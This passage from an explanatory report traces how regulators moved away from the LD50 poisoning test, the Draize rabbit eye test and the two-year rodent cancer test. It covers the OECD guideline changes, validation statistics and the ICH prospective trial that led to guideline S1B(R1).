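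| Acute toxic class | 423 | 1996 | 7 on average | 2–3 | Range |
| Up-and-down | 425 | By June 1999 | 6–9 | 2–3 | LD50 with confidence interval |

According to CCAC, the overall reduction is from 25 animals to between five and nine. A chemical with a true LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg shows how each method works.

The British Toxicology Society proposed the fixed dose procedure in 1984. It looks for "evident toxicity", meaning clear signs of poisoning which suggest that the next higher dose would cause severe suffering or death. As OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001) explains, the laboratory may use only doses of 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg, with 5,000 in exceptional cases. The test goes as follows:

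1. One rat receives 300 mg/kg, the starting dose when nothing is known about the chemical. It becomes clearly ill but survives.
2. Four more rats receive the same dose. Some become ill, and none die.
3. The laboratory stops. Since 300 mg/kg made the rats ill without killing them, and the next dose would probably be lethal, the chemical belongs in Category 4.

The laboratory would have moved to a lower dose if two or more of the five had died, and to a higher dose if none had shown any signs of poisoning.

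The acute toxic class method uses the same doses but tests rats in groups of three and counts deaths. For example, two groups might survive 300 mg/kg, and all three rats in the next group might die at 2,000 mg/kg. The LD50 must then lie between those doses, which again means Category 4, and the test has used nine rats.

In the up-and-down procedure, the dose for each rat depends on whether the previous one survived. According to OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), the laboratory starts just below its best guess of the LD50, or at 175 mg/kg if it has no guess, and usually waits 48 hours between animals. It multiplies the dose by about 3.2 after a survival and divides it by the same factor after a death. In one example, the first two rats survive 175 and 550 mg/kg, and the third dies at 2,000. The next four alternate between surviving 550 and dying at 2,000. The test then stops because the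 outcome has reversed five times among six consecutive animals. A computer estimates the LD50 at about 1,100 mg/kg, the value that makes this pattern of deaths most likely. The test used seven rats, three of which died.

These methods are less reliable when animals vary greatly in their tolerance. If the slope is 1 instead of 4, a dose of 300 mg/kg kills 30% of rats. In an acute toxic class test, there is then a 22% chance that at least two of the first three rats die and the laboratory moves down to 50 mg/kg when it should have moved up. The OECD's statistical comparison found that all three methods are likely to perform poorly for such chemicals. The fixed dose procedure's errors, however, almost always lead to a stricter label.

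*Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) measured how often test methods agreed in the files that companies had submitted under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law. Repeated tests under Guideline 401 fell on the same side of 2,000 mg/kg in 93% of cases. Guidelines 401 and 420 agreed in 90% of cases, but 401 and 423 in only 74%. About three quarters of the chemicals the team used for modelling lay above 2,000 mg/kg, and with such a mix two unrelated tests would agree about 62% of the time, so 74% is only about 12 points better than chance. The acute toxic class method (Guideline 423) used fewer animals, but its results were less consistent with the old ones. A disagreement does not show which test was wrong.

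### The British refusal and the deletion

By 1998, OECD members were planning to delete Guideline 401. Experts met in Rome that year and in Arlington in 1999 to compare the three alternatives with what regulators needed. In June 1999, the members concluded that the alternatives could not yet meet every need, and that Guideline 401 could not always do so either. They decided to revise all three alternatives before deleting the guideline.

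In September 1998, an amendment to Britain's law on animal experiments came into force, under which the government could license a test only if there was no valid, practicable and accepted alternative. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 21 October 1999 vol 605 cc141-2WA* (1999), the government accepted legal advice on 21 October 1999 that it could therefore no longer license the LD50 test to meet international requirements. A month later, according to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that officials were reviewing about 50 older licences and that the European Commission had formally urged the OECD to withdraw the guideline. The government still allowed for exceptions where no exact alternative existed, but in April 2000 it announced that it would grant no new licences for the test.

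According to Hansard, Britain still issued 13 licences for the test between 1995 and 1998 and another in 1999, although British toxicologists had invented the fixed dose procedure and the OECD had accepted it in 1992. Mutual acceptance had helped to keep Guideline 401 in place, but it now made the guideline easier to give up, because other OECD members also had to accept data from the new guidelines. A British company could therefore stop using the old test without losing its foreign markets.

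The harmonised classes removed much of the remaining demand for exact LD50s. The OECD's members endorsed the class boundaries in November 1998, and the revised guidelines use them as test doses. An OECD expert group also agreed that regulators could classify mixtures from ranges instead of exact values. The OECD adopted the revised Guideline 420 on 17 December 2001 and deleted Guideline 401 exactly a year later.

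Companies thus had an officially accepted alternative for ten years before Guideline 401 was deleted. Continuing to use Guideline 401 was lock-in for a company that needed only a label in a country whose classes matched the fixed doses, because the alternative could assign that label with a fraction of the animals. Guideline 401 was still more useful for companies selling in countries with different classification schemes, until the class boundaries were harmonised or the companies could use the up-and-down procedure.

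### What remains of the LD50

The deletion removed a test procedure, but the LD50 remained in use. Guideline 425 still produces an LD50, and the harmonised categories are ranges of LD50 values, even when a laboratory infers the range from signs of illness rather than deaths. *#602 Acute oral toxicity*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, lists the oral LD50 as the typical result of such studies for pesticides.

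Keeping the unit made switching easier, because regulators could sort every old LD50 into the new classes without repeating a test. Of the 13,832 studies Luechtefeld and colleagues found in the European files, 75% had used the deleted guideline. In translation research, by contrast, nobody can convert an old BLEU score into a COMET score without the original output.

Laboratories have also looked for ways to avoid using animals altogether. In the neutral red uptake test, they expose mouse or human skin cells to a chemical and measure how much dye the surviving cells absorb. A US committee endorsed the test in 2006, and the OECD issued guidance on it in 2010, but only for choosing the first dose in an animal test. Because the test uses skin cells, it cannot detect whether a substance stops the heart or paralyses breathing.

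Computer models learn from the old LD50s instead. Luechtefeld and colleagues trained theirs on 1,059 chemicals, of which 268 had an LD50 below 2,000 mg/kg:

- A simple model gave each chemical the majority verdict of its five most similar neighbours. It recognised 53.7% of the toxic chemicals and 89.1% of the others.
- A small neural network combined that verdict with 27 properties of the molecule. On chemicals it had not seen, it recognised 70.7% of the toxic ones and 71.6% of the others.

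At those rates, the network would miss about 79 of the 268 toxic chemicals and wrongly flag about 225 of the other 791 as toxic. Luechtefeld and colleagues judged their models too inaccurate for predicting hazards, but described them as fairly naive and expected better data to improve them. A more accurate model would spare animals, but it would still predict what kills rats, so Zbinden's objection that the LD50 is a weak guide to human poisoning would still apply.

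Results from a 28-day feeding study, which many chemicals need anyway, were better at predicting low acute toxicity. Among 3,309 chemicals for which that study found no harm at daily doses above 200 mg/kg, 94.5% also had an LD50 of at least 2,000 mg/kg, compared with 84% of all the chemicals analyzed. Regulators who accepted this inference could skip many single-dose tests, although the 28-day study also uses animals.

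By July 2026, the OECD had guidelines for using cells to test whether a chemical causes skin allergies. Scientists have broken the allergic reaction down into a few known steps and can test each one separately, whereas a poison can kill in many different ways. In *Help us gain a ban on the LD50*, the British group Animal Aid argues that a non-animal replacement called AcutoX already exists and asks the government to ban lethal-dose tests outright.

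### Animal welfare and scientific criticism

The OECD attributes the deletion of Guideline 401 mainly to concern for animal welfare. Its 2001 guidance describes the guideline as the test most heavily criticised on welfare grounds, and calls this concern the "driving force" behind the alternatives. The laws that put pressure on the test also aimed to protect animals. Britain acted under its law on animal experiments, and the European Union deleted the method from its rules because alternatives that used fewer animals were available.

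The dates alone don't show which of the two causes prompted the British Toxicology Society's 1984 proposal. Zbinden and Flury-Roversi's review appeared in 1981, and by 1983 the activist Henry Spira was coordinating a Coalition to Abolish the LD50. Zbinden also raised both objections, and Luechtefeld and colleagues quote his description of the test as "a ritual mass execution of animals".

Regulators adopted the changes that saved animals or reduced suffering, but kept the LD50 as the basis for labels. This suggests that the scientific criticism did not prevail on its own, since it gave them at least as much reason to adopt the studies of organ damage that Zbinden and Flury-Roversi wanted, or the symptom score that Carstensen and colleagues proposed. The fixed dose procedure partly follows these proposals by recording signs of illness, but it converts them back into a range of LD50 values.

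Scientific criticism was still necessary. Regulators could use at least two thirds fewer animals because toxicologists had shown that assigning a chemical to a broad toxicity class does not require a precise LD50, and because validation studies had shown that the new methods mostly led to the same labels. Without that evidence, regulators would have had to accept a risk to people in order to use fewer animals.

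The inhalation test for poisonous gases and dusts suggests that the two kinds of pressure were not enough without an accepted replacement. This test also kills animals and produces a median, the LC50 (lethal concentration, 50%). Yet *A statistical evaluation of the effects of gender differences* describes how, around 2010, the internationally accepted version still followed much the same design as the deleted Guideline 401.

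## The Draize rabbit test for eye irritation

The Draize test for eye damage was harder to replace than the LD50. Toxicologists could compare newer poisoning tests with the LD50 fairly easily, because they all dosed rats and led to the same broad classes. From 1944, laboratories used the Draize test to judge whether a substance would hurt people's eyes by putting it in rabbits' eyes. Developers who wanted to use cells or slaughterhouse tissue instead had to show that their results matched the rabbit results, even though repeated rabbit tests often gave conflicting results.

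### A score out of 110

John Draize, Geoffrey Woodard and Herbert Calvery of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the test in a 1944 paper. Prinsen, Hendriksen and colleagues (2017), in *The Isolated Chicken Eye test to replace the Draize test in rabbits*, explain how it works. A technician pulls out a rabbit's lower eyelid, puts 0.1 millilitres of the substance into the pouch, holds the lids together for a second and lets go. The other eye stays untreated for comparison. An observer inspects the eyes after 1, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and for up to three weeks if the damage lasts. The original scoring system turns the observer's grades into a single number:

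| Part of the eye | Grades | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornea | Cloudiness (0–4), area affected (1–4) | cloudiness × area × 5 | 80 |
| Iris | Inflammation (0–2) | grade × 5 | 10 |
| Conjunctiva (the lining of the eyelids and the white of the eye) | Redness (0–3), swelling (0–4), discharge (0–3) | sum × 2 | 20 |

Suppose an observer gives the cornea 2 for cloudiness and 2 for area, the iris 1, and the conjunctiva 2, 2 and 1. The score is 20 + 5 + 10 = 35. This observer could faintly see the details of the iris through the cloudy cornea. A second observer who could not see them at all would give cloudiness a 3, and the score would rise to 45.

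When the FDA adopted the test in 1961, it knew that observers graded eyes differently, and in 1964 it issued an illustrated guide to help them. According to NICEATM (2005), a US government centre that evaluates alternatives to animal tests, the first American rules required at least six rabbits. The OECD's Test Guideline 405 recommended three in 1981. Mutual acceptance of data then gave companies the same reason to use Guideline 405 as the LD50 guideline. Around 2010, the US rules for household products still called for six rabbits, and up to 18 if the first results were unclear.

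Like the LD50 guideline, Guideline 405 came with a warning. It acknowledged that the results applied to people only to a limited degree, and that albino rabbits were more sensitive than people to most irritants.

Regulators no longer use the total out of 110. Under the Globally Harmonised System, a substance belongs in Category 1 (serious eye damage) if it causes very high grades in the cornea or iris, or if any rabbit has not recovered after 21 days. Milder damage that heals belongs in Category 2, which regulators may divide into 2A and 2B, with 2B for damage that heals within a week. A substance that scores 35 could therefore fall into either main category, depending on how long the damage lasts.

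### Repeated tests with different results

Carrol Weil and Robert Scala published the best-known comparison between laboratories in 1971. Adriaens, Barroso and colleagues (2013), in *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*, report that up to 24 laboratories tested nine substances. Some laboratories rated certain substances the most irritating of the set, while others rated the same ones the least irritating. Weil and Scala attributed these disagreements mainly to the way observers read the eyes. A later study of seven materials in ten laboratories also found significant differences in the grades, although most laboratories could tell irritants from harmless materials.

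Luechtefeld's team, which compared LD50 methods in the European registration files, used the same files to study eye tests. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, found 9,782 Draize results for only 3,420 substances. For 491 substances with at least two classifiable results, they calculated how likely each outcome was, given another result for the same substance:

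| One result | Other result: Category 1 | 2A | 2B | Not irritating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (46 substances) | 73% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Category 2A (138) | 4.2% | 32.9% | 3.5% | 59.4% |
| Category 2B (86) | 0.2% | 4% | 15.5% | 80.2% |
| Not irritating (400) | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 93.9% |

Harmless results were the most repeatable, partly because most substances are harmless. In the middle categories, a second test was more likely to find no irritation than to confirm the first result.

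These percentages are rough. Companies had borrowed 2,076 of the 9,782 results from tests on similar substances. Also, 69 substances had exactly 45 results each, which suggests that companies filed the same set of studies for whole families of chemicals. Differences between members of a family would then look like failures to repeat a result. The program the team used to interpret the companies' wording could classify only 491 of the 1,279 substances with repeated studies. Several of the researchers work at a centre that promotes alternatives to animal testing. Even so, the 1971 study found large disagreements when laboratories deliberately tested the same materials.

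### Did the test miss severe irritants?

A defender of the rabbit test could reply that mistakes about mild irritants matter little as long as the test catches substances that can blind people. Adriaens and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They pooled the records of rabbits that had received Category 1 chemicals, drew three rabbits at random 10,000 times, and classified each trio as if it were a new test. About 89% of the trios came out as Category 1 again, 11% as Category 2, and almost none as harmless. *Analysis of the Estimated Underclassification and Overclassification Likelihoods* (Haseman, Choksi and colleagues, 2005) estimated from 181 studies of severe irritants that a three-rabbit test would put 4.3% to 13.2% of them in too low a class.

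Luechtefeld and colleagues reported a more worrying figure of 10.4% for severe irritants that another test found harmless. It comes from only 46 substances and has the weaknesses described above, but it includes differences between laboratories, which the random trios leave out. The true rate of serious misses is therefore probably between the two estimates.

The test is least reliable when lasting damage occurs in few rabbits. Among liquids that were in Category 1 only because the damage had not healed, 22% of Adriaens and colleagues' groups of three rabbits gave a lower classification. For seven of these ten liquids, only one rabbit had lasting damage, and four of those seven studies had used six rabbits. If a laboratory had used only three of the six, it would have had an even chance of leaving out the affected one. Using fewer rabbits was kinder, but it made the test more likely to miss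 such liquids.

All these figures compare rabbits with other rabbits. Haseman and colleagues looked for human data on how often the test was right about people but found none that were adequate. A 1% solution of the detergent Brij 58 blurred people's vision for up to about a day, although detergents of this kind had generally not damaged rabbits' eyes even at high concentrations. Other soaps and detergents hurt rabbits more than people. US emergency departments treated an estimated 39,200 work-related chemical eye injuries in 1998, but the records rarely identified the product, so nobody could check whether it had passed the rabbit test.

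The defence is therefore reasonable for severe irritants, which the test usually classified as at least irritating. It does not justify using rabbit results as the standard for judging other tests, especially tests of milder substances.

### How a noisy standard limits its replacements

Researchers validated a new eye test by comparing its results with Draize results for the same substances. They counted any disagreement as a mistake by the new test, even when the rabbit test was wrong.

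A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose every substance is either an irritant or harmless, and two Draize tests of the same substance agree 80% of the time. Each test is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80

The solution below one half is *e* = 0.113, so a Draize test is right 88.7% of the time. A perfect new test would agree with it only in those cases, so a regulator who required 90% agreement would reject the new test.

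The comparison also makes it hard to tell good replacements from mediocre ones:

| Error rate of the new test | Agreement with one Draize test |
|---|---|
| 0% (perfect) | 88.7% |
| 5.6% (half the Draize rate) | 84.4% |
| 11.3% (same as Draize) | 80.0% |
| 20% | 73.2% |

Researchers could reduce this problem by testing each substance on rabbits three times and using the majority result. In the example, the majority would be wrong only 3.5% of the time, so a perfect new test could reach 96.5% agreement. But this would take three times as many rabbits. Prinsen and colleagues report that the organisers of an early European validation study ruled out new rabbit tests on animal welfare grounds and relied on published results. This decision made it harder to validate alternatives to the rabbit test.

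The example assumes that errors are independent, but some errors come from the rabbit's anatomy and recur in every test. Unlike people, rabbits have a third eyelid that sweeps across the eye. When Prinsen's group tested 34 substances on isolated rabbit eyes, four irritated the isolated eyes but not those of live rabbits. All four repelled water, so they mixed poorly with tears and the third eyelid could quickly wipe them away. They were also moderate or severe skin irritants. The isolated eyes may have been a better guide to the danger to people, but the comparison counted all four results as errors.

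Regulators would accept a new test only if its results matched the rabbit test, which gave developers a reason to copy the rabbit eye instead of the human eye. When Prinsen's group looked for eyes from slaughterhouses, they expected pig eyes to be the most suitable because they resemble human ones. A pig's cornea is 600 to 700 micrometres thick, compared with about 530 in people and 400 in rabbits. The group chose chicken eyes, partly because their corneas are about as thick as a rabbit's and partly because the group's instrument could not measure the full swelling of a cornea as thick as a pig's.

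### The validation studies of the 1990s

Balls, Berg and colleagues (1999), in *Eye Irritation Testing*, describe a computer simulation of this problem. Even if a new test gave the same result every time, variation in the Draize scores would limit its correlation with them to between 0.89 and 0.95 for substances that scored from 0 to 100. For scores from 0 to 40, which are typical of cosmetics ingredients, the limit was between 0.65 and 0.80, because the same amount of noise lowers the correlation more when the substances' scores differ less.

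In a study by the European Commission and the British Home Office, 37 laboratories tested 60 chemicals using nine alternatives to the rabbit test. The results typically had correlations below 0.6 with Draize scores. A perfectly repeatable test could have reached about 0.9 over the full range of scores, so noise in the rabbit data explains only part of the low correlations. Balls and colleagues also suspect unrefined procedures, the choice of chemicals and the use of the weighted Draize score as the standard.

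The cosmetics industry's own European study then tried ten methods on 55 ingredients and products, and could not confirm any of them as a replacement across the full range. The most promising method was a human tissue model. All its results from one laboratory fell within the predicted range, but those from the other tended to overstate the irritation. *Alternatives to animal experiments for eye irritation*, a Danish review, reports that the manufacturer stopped selling the model soon afterwards. The review judged most of the alternatives to be more reproducible than the rabbit test.

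Regulators also changed the target during a German study that ran from 1988 to 1994. The European rules began to treat damage that had not healed after 21 days as serious, however mild it was, so the researchers had to recalculate how to predict serious damage from their results. The change exposed a gap in the alternatives, because an isolated eye that survives for a few hours cannot show whether an injury would heal in three weeks. Adriaens and colleagues found that between 36% and 65% of Category 1 chemicals, depending on the database, were in that category only because the damage persisted.

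Comparisons with fresh rabbit data gave better results. Prinsen tested 44 substances on chicken eyes and live rabbits in parallel and found overall correlations between 0.82 and 0.91. Using one laboratory probably removed much of the noise, but that laboratory had also developed the test Prinsen was evaluating.

### The campaign against cosmetics testing

The pressure to find a replacement came largely from outside toxicology. On 15 April 1980, Henry Spira, who later coordinated the coalition against the LD50, bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* to ask how many rabbits Revlon blinded "for beauty's sake". Within a year, Revlon gave $750,000 for research on alternatives. Avon, Chanel and other cosmetics firms also contributed, and the money helped found a centre for alternatives to animal testing at Johns Hopkins University.

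The European Union's first attempt at a ban depended on progress with alternative tests. *Evaluation of alternatives to ocular irritancy tests*, a chapter of the Danish review, explains that the European Commission found the validation results disappointing and postponed the ban until 2000. The reference-standard problem could therefore delay the law as well as the new tests.

A later amendment banned animal tests of finished cosmetics from 2004 and of their ingredients from March 2009, whether or not replacements were ready. Cosmetics companies then had to judge eye safety without new rabbit tests, even though no single alternative had matched the Draize test across its full range. The ban did not cover paints, pesticides or industrial chemicals, so regulators of those products still had to decide which tests to trust.

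### Tests that each cover part of the range

Progress came when the OECD stopped looking for one test that could do everything. In 2009 it accepted two tests that use slaughterhouse tissue, but only for identifying serious damage. In Guideline 437, a laboratory applies the substance to a cow's cornea and measures how cloudy the cornea becomes and how much dye leaks through it:

score = cloudiness + 15 × dye leakage

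A score above 55 means serious damage. Since 2013, laboratories have also been able to use a score of 3 or less to show that a substance needs no warning. A score between 3 and 55 does not settle the classification. Guideline 438, which exposes chicken eyes to the substance for ten seconds, also leaves middle-range results unclassified.

The test in Guideline 492 uses lab-grown layers of human cells that resemble the surface of the cornea. If enough cells survive contact with a substance, the substance needs no warning. If too many die, the test does not show whether the damage would heal.

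Guideline 467, which the OECD adopted in 2022, combines such tests under fixed rules that leave no room for expert judgement. One procedure for solids works like this:

1. The laboratory tests the solid on human cells. If enough survive, the solid needs no warning.
2. Otherwise, the laboratory tests it on a cow's cornea. A strong reaction puts it in Category 1.
3. Every remaining solid goes into Category 2.

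Category 2 is thus what remains after the two tests have identified the extremes, and neither test has to recognise moderate irritation directly.

*Development of a Defined Approach for Eye Hazard Identification of Solid Chemicals* compares a procedure for solids with Draize classifications. The procedure correctly identified 77.4% of Category 1 solids, 52.3% of Category 2 solids and 70.0% of harmless ones. The OECD's minimum requirements were 75%, 50% and 70%. Repeated rabbit tests of irritants also often disagreed with each other. In Luechtefeld and colleagues' data, a second test confirmed Category 1 only 73% of the time, and a substance in 2A stayed somewhere in Category 2 only 36% of the time. The two sets of figures come from different chemicals, so the comparison is rough. The procedure's weak point is harmless solids, about three in ten of which get an unnecessary warning, whereas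 repeated rabbit tests agreed on 94% of harmless results.

The OECD allowed for the rabbit test's errors by accepting imperfect agreement with it, as Adriaens and colleagues had urged. But it still used Draize classifications as the standard, so the percentages do not measure how often Guideline 467 correctly predicts effects on human eyes.

### What regulators accept in 2025 and 2026

OECD's *Test No. 467* lets companies assign a substance to Category 1, Category 2 or neither using only a result from the guideline. It covers liquids, solids and surfactants (the active ingredients of soaps and detergents). The OECD added surfactants in June 2025, according to ICAPO (2025), a coalition of animal protection groups that takes part in the OECD's work on test guidelines. For these substances, companies can now replace the rabbit test completely.

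But the OECD has not deleted Guideline 405, and companies can still submit rabbit data. Since 2016, the European Union's chemicals law has required companies to start with non-animal tests, and it permits a rabbit test only if those cannot settle the classification. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts several laboratory alternatives. PETA's *A Leap Forward* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency's office for industrial chemicals encourages companies to submit results from human cells instead of rabbits.

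The case for calling the Draize test locked in is therefore stronger now than in the 1990s. The test's faults were public by 1971, but the alternatives available in the 1990s performed too poorly for noise in the rabbit data to fully explain their results. Companies now have a usable alternative to rabbits for classifying ordinary liquids and solids. If a company still uses rabbits for this purpose only because a regulator somewhere expects rabbit data, the test meets all four conditions for lock-in.

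## The two-year rodent test for cancer

Cancer may take decades to appear in people, so laboratories look for it in rats and mice, which live for only two or three years. They give the animals a substance for two years and count the tumours. Drug and pesticide regulators made this test a standard requirement, although toxicologists have argued since at least the 1970s about what its results mean for people. In 2022, drug regulators agreed that companies could sometimes skip the rat study, after a trial in which companies had to predict the results of their rat studies before they knew them.

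### Two species and hundreds of animals

The US National Cancer Institute developed the test in the 1960s. A typical study has a control group and three dose groups, each with about 50 male and 50 female rats, or about 400 rats in total. The laboratory then does the same with mice. Drug studies are often larger. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual number at 500 to 700 rats. After two years, pathologists examine dozens of tissues from each animal under a microscope and compare the tumour rates of treated and untreated animals.

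The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires these studies for pesticides used on food crops. Drug companies generally need them for any medicine that people take for six months or longer. The rules for medicines come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common requirements. Its 1997 guideline, S1B, recommended a long-term study, normally in rats, and a second study in mice. The second could last six months and use mice with an added or altered gene that makes them develop tumours sooner.

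### High doses, rodent tumours and chance

Groups of 50 are too small to detect a modest risk. If none of the untreated rats develops a certain tumour, at least five of the 50 treated rats must develop it for the difference to be statistically significant. A medicine that gave cancer to one patient in 100 would be a disaster, but at that rate, at least five treated rats would develop the tumour in fewer than one in 5,000 tests.

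Laboratories compensate with large doses, traditionally the highest that the animals can tolerate for two years. For drugs, the top dose may instead be one that puts 25 times as much of the drug in the animals' blood as patients have in theirs. Such doses can injure tissue, and the cells that divide to repair it have more chances to become cancerous. A dose too low to injure the tissue might not cause cancer. Van der Laan, Buitenhuis and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals*, note that too many drugs produce tumours in these studies, possibly just because the animals receive high doses for so long.

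Some tumours also arise in ways that do not apply to people. Male rats make large amounts of a protein that people do not make. When certain chemicals, including limonene from orange peel, bind to this protein, it builds up in the kidneys and damages them, which eventually leads to tumours. Mice get liver tumours so easily that these can be misleading about the risk to people, according to ICH's *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals S1B(R1)* (2022).

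Chance produces further false alarms because pathologists look for so many kinds of tumour. If they made 40 independent comparisons and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless substance would have an 87% chance of at least one. The real risk is lower, since many tumours are too rare in untreated rats to reach significance by luck. Regulators can set a stricter threshold, such as 0.5% per comparison, which would cut the chance of at least one false alarm in the 40 comparisons to 18% but make real effects easier to miss.

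### Do repeated tests agree?

Gottmann, Krämer and colleagues (2001) compared 121 pairs of results for the same chemicals, one from the US government's testing programmes and one from the published literature. The paired results agreed on whether the chemical caused cancer in 57% of cases. If about half the results in each source were positive, unrelated tests would agree about half the time. Agreement did not improve much after accounting for species, sex, strain and the organs affected.

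An earlier comparison had found much better agreement between tests. Gold, Wright and colleagues (1987), in *Reproducibility of results in "near-replicate" carcinogenesis bioassays*, identified 70 cases in which laboratories gave the same chemical by the same route to the same sex and strain of rodent. The experimenters' published conclusions disagreed in only nine. In 33 of the 35 cases where every test was positive, the tests also had at least one tumour site in common.

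Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of studies. Gold's pairs were close copies, whereas studies in the general literature vary in size, dose and quality. But scientists who publish a second study often know the result of the first, which may have made some of Gold's pairs more likely to agree. A carefully repeated test is therefore probably much more reliable than 57% suggests. A regulator who has only a single study from an unfamiliar laboratory should still trust it less than Gold's figures imply.

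### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the test point out that nearly all the substances known to cause cancer in people that scientists have tested thoroughly in animals caused tumours in at least one species. Sometimes the animal results came first. Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, gave rats a rare liver cancer before doctors reported the same cancer in factory workers in 1974. Melnick, Thayer and Bucher (2008), from the US institute that houses the government's rodent testing programme, add that national and international health agencies treat tumours in well-conducted animal studies as evidence of a possible risk to people.

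This record is weaker support for the standard test than it seems. A substance counts as detected if any experiment in any species was positive, and a test that finds tumours with half of the substances tested will catch most real carcinogens. Alden and colleagues, whose figures appear in the review *Animal to human translation*, searched drug labels for signs of cancer in animals and people. Of 287 drugs tested in rodents, 161 were positive. The rodent tests were positive for 73% of the drugs linked to cancer in people, but only 20% of the positive drugs had such a link, compared with about 10% of the drugs that tested negative.

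The defenders' other argument is that a missed carcinogen costs more than a false alarm. Suppose it costs *C* times as much, and a regulator restricts a drug whenever the expected cost of a miss is larger. If *p* is the probability that the drug causes cancer in people, the regulator restricts it when

p × C > 1 − p

After a positive rodent test, *p* is 0.2, so the regulator restricts the drug if *C* is above 4. After a clean test, *p* is 0.1 and *C* must be above 9. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should restrict the drug whatever the test result. On these figures, the test affects the decision only if *C* is between 4 and 9. The figures probably understate the test's usefulness, because companies abandon some drugs after bad rodent results, and those drugs never get a label. Even so, the serious harm of missing a carcinogen is a reason for caution, but it justifies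 the rodent test only if the result can change what the regulator does.

### Predictions on record

In the 1990s, ICH's members already disagreed about the relevance of rodent studies. According to the FDA's notice *International Conference on Harmonisation; Proposed Change to Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing of Pharmaceuticals* (2013), the basic strategy stayed the same because there was no alternative. A proposal to drop the mouse study failed, but it led to the six-month option.

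Drug companies found a possible alternative in their past studies. Researchers at one US company looked at 60 drugs and found that when a rat study of six or twelve months showed no abnormal cell growth, the two-year study tended to find no tumours. Thirteen companies then pooled their data on 182 drugs. When a drug caused no suspicious tissue changes in the longer toxicity studies, no effects on hormones and no damage to genes, 82% of the two-year studies found no tumours. The companies considered the tumours in the other 18% of doubtful relevance to people. Analyses by the FDA, European regulators and Japanese companies gave similar results.

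All this evidence was retrospective. Someone who knows which drugs caused tumours can choose the warning signs to fit, and old files could not show whether regulators in different countries would agree about a new drug. ICH therefore ran a prospective trial, which Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues (2024), in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, describe:

1. A company with a rat study planned or under way wrote down what it expected the study to find and whether the result would be useful. It could not use interim results, and the study could not have run for more than 18 months, later cut to 14.
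2. Regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan judged the document independently, without knowing the company or the drug. Canada and Switzerland joined later.
3. The company finished the rat study as usual. No regulator could grant a waiver, however convincing the document was.
4. The regulators decided whether the rats had developed drug-related tumours before looking at the prediction for that drug.
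5. They compared the prediction with the result and discussed whether the study had added anything.

Each prediction put the drug in one of four categories. Category 1 was for drugs very likely to cause cancer in people, and Category 2 was for drugs whose risk to people was uncertain. Category 3a was for drugs likely to cause tumours in rats by a mechanism irrelevant to people, and 3b was for drugs unlikely to cause cancer in rats or people. Only Category 2 drugs needed a rat study.

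### What the rats showed

Twenty-five companies submitted 49 predictions by December 2017. One contained interim data, and three never got a matching study report, which left 45. In the table, a drug counts as 3a or 3b for the regulators if the company had proposed this and at least one regulator agreed:

| Category | Companies' choice | Regulators' choice | Regulators unanimous | Rats: tumours | Rats: unclear | Rats: no tumours |
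|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 3a | 14 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3b | 17 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

The regulators were unanimous on 28 of the 45 drugs. Companies put 31 drugs in Category 3, and at least one regulator agreed with the company on 24 of them. All the regulators agreed with the company on 12, or 27% of the 45, and Bourcier and colleagues use this figure to estimate the share of rat studies that companies could skip. For the other seven of the 31, every regulator wanted the rat study, and three of those studies then produced tumours or an unclear result.

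The forecasts of no tumours did fairly well, with one serious miss. A heart drug in Category 3b caused uterine cancer in rats at only about twice the exposure expected in patients. The six-month study had shown enlarged uteruses, but neither the company nor the regulators had recognised this as a warning. Under the new approach, they would have skipped the study that found the cancer. One miss in 12 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to 38%, so the trial was too small to show that such misses are rare.

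Forecasts of tumours were poor. Only four of the 12 drugs in Category 3a clearly caused tumours, some of them in unexpected places. For one drug, the company had predicted tumours in the liver and in one type of thyroid cell. The rats instead developed leukaemia and tumours in another type of thyroid cell, at 66 and 72 times patients' exposure. The regulators judged that none of the tumours in this category indicated a risk to people.

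The rat test also had failures. One company submitted an arthritis drug that suppressed the immune system. Patients on related drugs had developed cancer, but the rats did not. Bourcier and colleagues consider rodent studies poor predictors of cancers that result from a weakened immune system.

Even the rat results were open to interpretation. Regulators called eight of them unclear, and companies had reported seven of those eight as negative. In one, male rats had more of three kinds of skin tumour, but the increase was significant only when the three were added together.

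Companies also chose which drugs to submit. The first 25 submissions equalled only about a third of the number of rat study plans that the FDA's cancer committee received over the same period, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. ICH had said that it particularly wanted Category 3 cases, so 27% may be too high for drugs in general. But companies in the trial had little chance to answer regulators' doubts with further experiments, whereas they could in a real application. The timing of the predictions also leaves some doubt, because companies wrote 60% of them after the first year of dosing, when laboratory staff could already have noticed lumps on some animals.

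### Guideline S1B(R1)

ICH adopted the revised guideline, S1B(R1), on 4 August 2022. The Federal Register (2022) announced the US version on 2 November. It allows a *weight-of-evidence* assessment, an argument from all the available data about a drug, in place of the rat study. Companies have to consider six kinds of evidence:

- what the drug's intended target does in the body, and whether similar drugs have caused cancer
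- whether the drug also acts on other targets
- tissue changes in earlier animal studies, especially the six-month rat study
- effects on hormones
- damage to genes
- effects on the immune system

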